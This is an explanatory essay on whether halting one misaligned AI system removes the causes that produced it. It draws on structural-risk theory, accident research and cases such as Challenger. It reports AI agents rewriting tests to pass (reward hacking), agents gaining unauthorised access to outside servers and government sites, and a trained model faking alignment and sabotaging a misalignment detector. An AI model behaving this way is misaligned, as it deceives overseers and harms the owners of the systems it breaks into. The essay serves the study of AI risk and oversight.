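# Does stopping one misaligned AI system address what produced it? AI failures as collective, gradual outcomes

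## What it means to stop an AI system, and what may remain

When an AI system does something harmful or unwanted, the people who run it usually stop it by ending the program, taking the product offline or, in a serious case, halting work on a whole family of systems. Since about 2019, some researchers have argued that this response misses the cause of some failures. They say certain harms result from many separate choices by developers, users, rival firms and other AI systems, without anyone having decided on the harm, so removing one system leaves the cause in place. Others reply that most of the danger lies in the individual system, and that this is where people can do something about it.

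Suppose a software company sets an AI system to repair a faulty program and tells it that the job is done when the program passes a set of automatic tests. The repair turns out to be hard, and the system rewrites the tests so that any program would pass. An engineer notices and ends the run. The cheating has stopped, but what the company has fixed depends on what exactly it switched off.

A *model* is a trained AI system, stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. *Training* sets these weights. The model repeatedly tries to predict text or complete tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. When the score is a reward for how a task turned out, engineers call this reinforcement learning. After training, a company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines at once. Each running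 copy is an *instance*. An *agent* is an instance with a task, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and many steps in which to use them. The engineer ended one instance, but every other copy of the model keeps running with its weights unchanged.

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers or users did not want. Misalignment comes in degrees. Rewriting some tests is much milder than breaking into another company's servers to look for the answers. Rewriting tests is also an example of reward hacking, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as completing tasks in unintended ways to earn higher rewards, or to earn them more easily. If the developer's training procedure rewarded passed tests regardless of how the model got them to pass, then every copy of the model probably has the same habit, and so will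 the next model trained the same way. And if the training team left the scoring loose because a competitor was about to release something, then competitive pressure is also part of the cause, and ending a run does not remove it.

### From one run to a whole industry

"Stopping" an AI system can mean acts of very different scope. The narrowest is ending a run, and even then staff can misjudge whether to do it. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation. The staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July agents from the company's security evaluations broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets.

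A company can also halt a whole batch of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a scoring rule). Most of that training has since resumed. Such a pause stops both the behaviour and the learning, but a model keeps any bad habit it has already learned.

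*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sets out the options for a company whose customers reach its model over the internet. Short of a shutdown, the company can block particular users, cap the number of prompts, remove tools such as web browsing, or forbid high-stakes uses. The framework lists four forms of shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its data, and a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve its return. Under market removal, it adds that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem, since they may have the same fault.

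The fault may also lie outside the company. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a firm withdraws its model because people are using another company's leaked model to devise prompts that get past the firm's filters. Withdrawal stops the firm's model from providing instructions for making pathogens, but the leaked model stays in circulation. The same method may work on every other model on the market, so the firms and regulators in the scenario hold emergency meetings about withdrawing other models too.

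Withdrawing a model is easy only while little depends on it. Microsoft took down the chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down the model Galactica after three days. When a company withdraws a model that thousands of businesses have built on, applications break, customers leave for competitors, and the company may fall behind a less cautious one. Developers have been vague about when they would accept those consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety framework's promise to "pause development when necessary" and criticizes it for not specifying what would trigger a pause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, asks for tested playbooks covering when to freeze further training of a model, cut off access to it or return to an older version.

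Changing how a company trains its models is a still broader step, because the company stops producing models with the habit. In the invented case, the developer would start to score how the program passed its tests as well as whether it passed.

The broadest intervention is to change what the organisation or the industry rewards. A repeated mistake at Anthropic suggests why that might matter. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the scoring procedure more than once. In one case, the bug affected 8% of the training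 environments. The author, who calls this part wild speculation, guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, fixing each faulty environment would not change the arrangement that kept producing them.

The response to a single incident can include most of this range. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped evaluation runs, quarantined the weights of the main model involved, paused training, began changing what its graders reward, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run.

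People respond to AI failures in many ways besides withdrawing or limiting the system. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. An entry could carry up to five labels. Depending on the database, 20 to 25% of the classified entries mentioned a restriction on the system or its use, 30 to 43% an investigation into what had happened, and 34 to 45% some action by courts, police or regulators. These figures provide little evidence of which responses work, because they record what the press reported, including promises. Lawsuits are also more likely than retraining to make the news.

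*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and discusses at length how people may have it at one level and lack it at another. An engineer who can end any run at will may still have no control over what the next model learns, and the whole company may have none over the pace its rivals set.

### Accident, misuse and structure

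The usual vocabulary for these wider causes comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into *misuse*, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and *accident*, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories pick out only the last step in the chain of causes, the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed also looking at *structure*, the incentives and relations among the people and organisations involved. Structural risk can exist even where no one misuses anything and every machine works as designed. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one much-debated reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so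 helped to start a war that many of them were fighting defensively.

Analysts of misuse ask whether a malicious person with less motive or less access would have done the harm, and analysts of accidents ask whether a more careful engineer would have prevented it. In both cases, they expect the danger to drop if one agent behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would leave the danger about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to learn why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

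In their account, AI and the structure around it affect each other. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles, the second state would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without AI weapons. The situation can also change how people build AI, as it did before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

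By 2026, as Chin and colleagues note, AI risks were commonly divided into misuse, misalignment and structural risk. This division makes it easy to assign each incident to only one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues against doing so, because structure is first of all a perspective that one can take on any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. A similar description fits the agent that rewrote its tests, since the company did not intend the behaviour and pressure on the developer may have made it more likely.

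Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is the danger of an abrupt, large-scale event, caused by superintelligent AI, that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An accumulative risk is the danger that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse it could not recover from.

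### Three claims that people run together

Writers on structure often move through three different claims without marking the steps between them. The first is that many choices contributed to a harm. The second is that the harm would have happened even without any one of those choices. The third is that people should therefore shift their effort from individual AI systems to the process around them.

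The Uber crash shows that an outcome can have many contributors and still be preventable by a single change. The engineers, the executive who was evaluating the unit, and the competitors whose cars set the standard all made choices that contributed to the death. Yet according to the investigators' findings, the engineers alone could have prevented it by leaving the emergency brake on, which would have stopped the car.

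Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that the disabled brake was one of several dangerous trade-offs in that unit, and that engineers under the same pressure might have made another the following month. This is a fair point, but it changes the question from that crash to crashes of that kind. Much of the dispute about stopping AI systems has the same ambiguity. Ending a run may well prevent the harm at hand without changing how often similar harms occur.

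Removing one contributor makes no difference when there are more contributions than the outcome requires, or when someone steps in to replace the missing one. Suppose ten factories each put one unit of waste into a lake, and the fish die if the lake receives more than six. Closing one factory leaves nine units, and the fish still die. If the lake can take nine, closing any one factory saves them. But if a new factory opens to serve the closed one's customers, the fish die in either case. The number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to whether removing one will help. That depends on how close the total is to the threshold and how quickly a replacement appears. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for the case where replacements do appear. Such a process tends to run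 its course whichever agents carry out its steps.

Even where removing one system would change nothing, shifting effort to the process that produced it is justified only if several other premises hold. People must be able to change that process without unreasonable sacrifice, which is far from obvious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that shared norms require an agreed definition of the problem, agreed lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish those who cross them. Additional effort must also do more good there than it would on individual systems. Finally, the two kinds of work must compete for the same people and money, and neither can depend on the other. Their independence is doubtful, since a rule against releasing models that cheat is of little use unless somebody can tell whether a given model cheats.

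Whittlestone and her co-author see no sense in asking how much priority "structural risk" deserves, because any risk can be analysed structurally. In their view, one can instead ask how much reshaping incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other responses, which seems the right comparison. Critch argues as forcefully as anyone against stopping single systems, but he regards work on agents and work on processes as complementary.

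### What a stop achieves in any case

Stopping a system still ends the immediate harm, at least from the copies the stop reaches, and nobody has to understand the cause first. *Deployment Corrections* points out that nuclear reactors, lifts and stock exchanges have emergency shutdowns for this reason. In its framework, root-cause analysis comes after containment.

Stopping a system can also preserve evidence if the company keeps the model's weights and records to study later. Destroying the model and its data removes the danger, but also much of what could explain it. Outsiders have an interest in this evidence too. After the Hugging Face break-in, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its internal documents, according to Axios.

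Stopping an AI system also gives people time to fix it, though how much that helps depends on whether anyone knows what to change. In 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report how it had addressed the problems. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring, as Popchanovska and colleagues recount.

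The pauses of 2026 have been harder to end. In September OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, this time because agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Those incidents dated from the summer, so they do not prove that the measures OpenAI announced in August had failed. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in a September assessment of its own incidents that it could not identify a single root cause. It did find that what it calls "biased reasoning" had become less common across its released models, and it hypothesizes that changes to the training environments were responsible.

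## How harm builds up from choices that each look acceptable

Until 1959 a passenger train served Ithaca, New York. It ran in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and people who could go by car, bus or plane often did. In May of that year the railway closed the line because the service no longer earned enough. Travellers who had often chosen other transport were dismayed to lose the train.

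In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, described how travellers decided about one journey at a time, while the railway had to decide once about the whole line. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's central argument that when a hundred customers each choose an option and the market combines their choices into one large outcome, they would not necessarily have voted for that outcome.

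Each traveller had assumed that the train would still be there next time. Kahn suggested testing whether its disappearance was a real loss by asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep it. If the pledges came to more than people had been spending on fares, the market had failed them. Kahn's only evidence that the pledges would have been higher was introspection. The test is still useful, because people can miss things they would never have paid for.

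The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern in the loss of American wetlands. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), he reports that almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts. Nobody had planned this, and Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. Unlike in Ithaca, where a railway company made the final decision, the bodies that could have set an overall limit on marsh conversion left the matter to lower levels by default.

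### A firm that removes its checks

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent change its payment software. The agent makes thousands of changes a year, and 100 of them would do serious harm. Four people check every change, each in a different way, and each catches 90% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful change in 10,000 gets past all four, which is an average of one per century. But the checks are slow, and over time the firm drops three.

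| Checks left | Harmful changes that get through | Chance of a year without any |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100 years | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 10 years | 90% |
| 2 | 1 a year | 37% |
| 1 | 10 a year | almost none |

Suppose that three managers are each responsible for one of these checks, and that all three drop theirs in the same month without telling each other. Like the travellers in Ithaca, each manager assumes that everything else will stay the same. If the other checks did stay, each would be right that dropping one of four adds nine harmful changes a century, which seems acceptable in exchange for faster work. Adding up the three estimates, the firm would expect 28 harmful changes a century, but it gets 1,000.

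Removing checks slowly helps less than one might expect. The firm has a 90% chance of a year without harm after the first removal, and a better than one in three chance even after the second. A manager who waits a year and sees no harm has therefore learned very little about whether the next check can be safely removed.

These calculations hold only if the checks are independent, and real checks seldom are. If all four people overlook the same kinds of mistake, the last three checks never caught anything and removing them does no harm, so the managers may be right. They would need to test the checks on known faults to find out, because a year without incidents could occur whether they are right or wrong.

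Stopping the agent immediately ends its harmful changes. If the firm then puts a similar agent behind the one remaining check, ten harmful changes a year will again get through. Restoring any one check would reduce that to one a year. An agent that proposed only one harmful change a year would reduce the rate to one in ten years, even with only one check. So although many choices produced the harm, improving the agent that much would help as much as restoring two checks.

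Small risks also add up through repetition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit describes engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million, even though each of a reactor's many components has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors and components, the engineers will soon have run the risk a million times, and by then a catastrophe is more likely than not. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that handles millions of requests.

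### When each of several causes is enough

Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This "but-for" test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of civil wrongs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. It works well enough for the firm above, because nine in ten of the harmful changes that got through would have failed if any one manager had kept the check.

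The test fails when each of several causes would have been sufficient alone. Suppose two banks' trading programs sell the same stock in the same second, and either sale alone would have made the price collapse. Removing just one sale would not have prevented the collapse, so under the test, neither bank caused it, even though their two sales were the only reason it happened.

In Parfit's version, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would be fatal. Both clearly act wrongly, even though neither makes a difference given what the other does. Parfit explains this by considering their acts as a set, so that each shooter does wrong because the two together kill. The set must be the smallest group whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. Otherwise it could include bystanders, since the victim would also have lived if both shooters and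 a bystander had all acted differently.

Even this rule is hard to apply to groups with more members than they need. In another of Parfit's cases, the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, but five people stand on it. Any four of them would be enough, so there is no single smallest group that saves the miners. The case of the ten factories and the polluted lake has the same structure.

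Courts have departed from their own test in such cases. They hold two wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause the harm, and all three when any two of three acts would have sufficed. Wright (2001) discusses a more general rule, the NESS test, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first bank's sale counts as a cause because the sale and the state of the market were sufficient without the second bank, and the state of the market alone was not.

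Liability is harder to assign for omissions. For example, one engineer might fail to connect an alarm while another, whose job is to watch for it, is asleep. Either failure alone would have let the accident happen. According to the encyclopedia, courts mostly hold neither person liable in such cases, even if both had a legal duty to act. Someone who would have been liable for neglecting a safeguard can therefore escape liability because someone else neglected another. Much of what goes wrong around AI systems consists of checks that nobody carried out, so this exception could cover many cases.

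However, the but-for test is the right one for somebody deciding whether to stop a system. Halting one of the two trading programs would not have saved the share price, whatever a court might later decide about the bank that ran it. But stopping a system that did nothing wrong can prevent a great deal of harm if that harm would not happen without it.

### Can a negligible contribution matter?

The manager who drops a check changes the odds by an amount that someone could calculate, but in other cases a single contribution seems to change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such cases in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, summarises the paper's best-known example. A hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits arrive and each take one bean from every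 plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take all the beans.

Glover would count each bandit's act as a fraction of the total harm. Every bandit leaves with a hundred beans, so each has in effect stolen one lunch. Glover limits this "principle of divisibility" to harms that grow with each contribution, even if the increase is too small to measure. Where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, a vote beyond the winning margin does not change the result, and Glover accepts that an act with no effect cannot be wrong because of its effects. But people often overlook an act's side effects. A party that loses votes looks like a lost cause, so it loses more. Similarly, once one team in a firm has dropped a check, the next team will find its own check harder to defend.

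Giving each person an equal share of the credit for a group's result can mislead people who have to choose where to act. Parfit imagines someone who can either join four people who are already certain to save a hundred miners, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. Dividing the credit by five makes joining seem better, because it gives each rescuer twenty lives instead of ten. But joining saves nobody extra, and the other ten people die. A fifth auditor who examines a model that four others have already examined thoroughly is in much the same position.

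Parfit's case of the harmless torturers resembles Glover's bandits, but the harm is more serious. Originally, each of a thousand torturers had one victim and turned the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times, until the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms. For readers who reject that, he also argues that an act can be wrong because many such acts together cause suffering.

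That second explanation applies only if each torturer knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will act in the same way. The three managers did not know about each other, so they are not to blame under this principle. It would apply to a manager who had learned that the other two checks were gone. An organisation that tells its members which checks others have dropped therefore changes what they can be blamed for, and also helps them estimate the effects of their choices more accurately.

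Many philosophers try to answer the problem with expected value, the size of an effect multiplied by its probability. Parfit's example is an American presidential election, in which a voter in a large marginal state might have a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. If the result affects two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average gain per person, so voting is worthwhile if that gain is more than half the burden of voting. Julia Nefsky doubts that this calculation always favors acting. In some cases there may be no threshold that one more act could cross, and in others the chance of making a difference may be too small to outweigh even a minor inconvenience.

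Nefsky argues instead that an act can help without making a difference. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016), she observes that people often vote because they want to do something towards a candidate's victory, without thinking their own vote will decide it. She thinks they are right. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023), she adds that a contribution can help only in "open" cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, and not in "closed" ones, where it is already settled. In one example, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply ten thousand thirsty men in the desert, so one pint gives each man about a drop. Pouring in a pint can help if the water level depends on the donors, but it is useless if a machine is certain to fill the cart anyway.

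Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, states the conditions more exactly. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome only if, when the person acts, the outcome might still not occur, partly because too few people act that way, and might still occur, partly because enough do. Asker also argues that Nefsky's account falls short of her own standards. Nefsky faults the expected-value approach for not supplying a weighty reason in every relevant case, and Asker contends that Nefsky's account doesn't either.

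The distinction between open and closed cases is still useful despite the dispute over reasons. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is a claim that the case is closed. That might be true of a particular product in a particular year, but someone has to show it. While the case is open, one firm's restraint can help change the outcome even if nobody can identify a harm that it alone prevented.

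### Many hands

In large organisations, it is hard to tell who contributed what. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Thompson argued that officials can still be personally responsible, depending on what each of them caused and whether they acted voluntarily, though people often take the phrase to mean that nobody is. He rejected two usual solutions, which place responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or on the group as a whole.

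The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), listing it as one of four obstacles to accountability. The others were the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and an industry that claimed ownership of its programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. After one of the early overdoses, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, changed the design, and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. Investigators later identified software errors behind them, along with a history of poor testing and overconfidence.

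In *TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI, starting with whether one identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If no group is, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If one is, they sort the harm by what the group's members expected and intended. These harms range from effects that were bigger or worse than the members had foreseen, through wilful indifference, to use of the technology as a weapon by criminals or states. Type 1 keeps the classification complete, because questions about the creators' intentions make little sense when there is no unified creator.

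The first example of Type 1 is an invented algorithm that predicts facts about people from public information. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders lose out on jobs, and some of them steal to live. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and news of the arrests makes its later predictions more pessimistic. If one employer stopped using it, little would change for applicants, because other firms would still use it. In the second example, automated companies gradually come to trade mainly with each other, until people can neither direct them nor do without them.

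Their real example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. It fits the category less neatly than they suggest. In a joint report later that year, the US securities and futures regulators traced the start of the fall to one investment firm's program for selling a very large number of futures contracts. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, without regard to price. As other programs traded the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the firm's program sold faster. A different setting on that program might have prevented the crash that day. However, an automatic five-second pause by the exchange halted the slide in futures by stopping everyone's trading in them at once.

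For harms of this kind, Critch and Russell want institutions that can observe how algorithms interact across the whole economy. They compare the problem to lead in food, which regulators test for because amounts too small to notice in any one meal can add up to damage a population. The comparison is a good argument for measuring totals, but it does not establish that a global observer of computing would know which totals to worry about. Critch and Russell accept that the discipline such an observer would need does not yet exist.

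### How organisations drift

Researchers studying industrial accidents had been working on a similar problem for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. In such systems, several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine to cause a serious accident. More safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can interact.

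Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, responded to Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had both of the properties he described but remarkably few disasters. They attributed this record to constant training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. Their examples suggest that dangerous technology does not make accidents inevitable, but they also show that preventing accidents takes a lot of continuous effort.

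Engineers have begun to apply methods from this tradition to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from the premise that a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. In the method they adapt, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then map who or what controls each process and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked through only a simple arrangement, leaving systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later.

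"Risk Management in a Dynamic Society" (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, explains why a safe arrangement may not stay safe. People have room to vary how they do their work. Managers push them to cut costs, and they themselves look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safe operation, which is usually harder to see than a budget or a deadline. Where there are several layers of protection, breaching one has no visible effect, so how close one person is to an accident depends on which layers others have already breached. The firm with four checks is a numerical example of this.

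Rasmussen's cases included the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about ship design, harbour layout, schedules and crew duties, each for local reasons. Rasmussen thought that if such an organisation avoids one trigger, another will probably set off the accident later. This claim matters most for stopping a single AI system, and the history of one organisation allows at least a rough test of it.

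### *Challenger* and *Columbia*

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In the cold, a rubber ring had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had first found damage to such a ring after a flight in 1981. They investigated, concluded there was enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. More flights came back with damage, some of it worse, and each safe return supported the judgement that the shuttle could fly with such damage.

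The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them to keep to a schedule. Over time, however, people had slowly widened the range of results they considered acceptable, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The word "deviance" can mislead, because each step looked like ordinary engineering to the people involved.

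After the accident NASA, the US space agency, redesigned the joint, and shuttles flew again from 1988. They completed 87 missions without losing a crew. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of *Columbia* during launch and struck the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up while re-entering the atmosphere, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had been coming off for most of the programme's history. The original design requirements did not allow this, but shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

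The board that investigated *Columbia* concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It found that, as before the 1986 *Challenger* accident, managers under schedule and budget pressure took past success as evidence of safety and asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. NASA had fixed the part that failed in 1986, but a different part failed after managers had accepted its earlier problems in a similar way.

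That is probably the best evidence for Rasmussen's claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The 1986 investigators had also criticised how NASA made decisions, and NASA had set up a new safety office in response. The 2003 board judged that this office lacked the independence it needed. So NASA had tried to fix its organisation as well as the shuttle's parts, and the loss of *Columbia* is evidence against half-hearted reform as much as against fixing parts. The board's diagnosis was also not entirely independent of the theory, because Vaughan joined its staff and helped to write the chapter that compared the two accidents. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, but with only two losses, the difference might reflect real improvement or luck.

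The redesign also achieved its purpose, since no booster joint destroyed another shuttle. But a critic in 1986 could have correctly said that it treated a symptom and left the underlying problems at NASA in place.

### Was there really no one who could have stopped it?

One objection to all of these cases is that outcomes said to have no *decision point*, meaning a moment at which an identifiable person or body could have prevented them by choosing otherwise, often did have one. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the launch went ahead. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and managers did not pursue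 the request. The investigating board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI received an alert and let the evaluation continue. Even in the Ithaca case, the railway could have chosen to keep the train running.

If the objection is right, talk of diffuse causes can serve as an excuse. A manager who overrides a warning may find it convenient to hear later that the culture was to blame. Thompson's argument for personal responsibility is partly a guard against that.

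The usual reply is that decision points stand out only afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were also told how an event had ended rated that ending as considerably more likely than other readers did, and most did not realise that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows which seal failed will find the memos about that seal, and may overlook a hundred memos raising equally serious concerns about parts that held.

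The reply is partly persuasive for *Challenger*. Thiokol's evidence looked mixed at the time, because one of the damaged seals came from a launch at 75 degrees. But the engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damage, although the data on the other flights were also available that evening. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights, the pattern was clear. All four launches below 65 degrees had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

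Before the *Challenger* disaster, somebody raised an objection, for a specific reason, with a person who had the authority to act on it, so hindsight cannot explain that objection away. The same is largely true of *Columbia*. Judging how badly the managers behaved would still require knowing how often they had heard similar warnings that came to nothing. The claim that the danger is clear only in hindsight holds much better for the marshes of Connecticut. An official who refused the two-hundredth permit would have saved one small tract, and nobody writing a memo about that tract would have warned of the loss of half the coast.

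A different decision can also prevent an accident without removing its cause. If NASA had postponed the launch, *Challenger* would probably have flown safely on a warmer day, with the same joints and the same people judging them. But a team at Thiokol had been working on the seals since the summer of 1985, and NASA had already ordered new casings with a stronger joint. One or a few postponements might have given NASA time to put the better joint into service before the next very cold morning.

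## What ending one run leaves in the model and its training

Ending one run of an AI model leaves the fault in every other copy, much as postponing *Challenger*'s launch would have left the same faulty joints in every other booster.

If a bank ends one instance of a model for stealing, the replacement has the same weights and therefore the same tendency to steal in the same circumstances, and the other instances learn nothing from the removal. Dismissing a human clerk for stealing is more effective, because the next clerk is a different person, probably an honest one, and the remaining staff have seen that stealing led to dismissal.

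What a model does depends on its prompt and partly on chance. Suppose a model cheats on one in a thousand difficult repairs, and customers give it 50,000 of them a day. It will cheat about fifty times a day, and an engineer who ends one run has dealt with one of those cases. If the developer retrains the model to cheat a tenth as often, there will be about 45 fewer cases a day, most of them at other companies. A bank could not improve its whole staff that quickly. A careless update spreads just as fast, however, and no update reaches copies that the developer does not run.

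One incident is also evidence about every other copy of the model, so it gives the developer a reason to search its records. Anthropic found its three intrusions by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company identified a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Identical copies are poor checks on one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents running the same model got the same forecasting questions wrong. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, N agents are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For copies of one model, ρ averaged 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single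 agent working alone. If the imaginary firm's four checks were four copies of one model, they would be much closer to a single check.

### How training produces the fault

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to repeat a shortcut it first found by chance. Suppose one of a model's many attempts at a programming task passes the tests by making the program exit before any of them can fail. The shortcut earns the full reward, so the model uses it more often, gets more reward, and may soon do little else. This can happen without anyone intending it, because whoever wrote the tests overlooked the early exit.

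What the model learns in programming may also affect how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that began with a model trained only to predict text. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave the model hints about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

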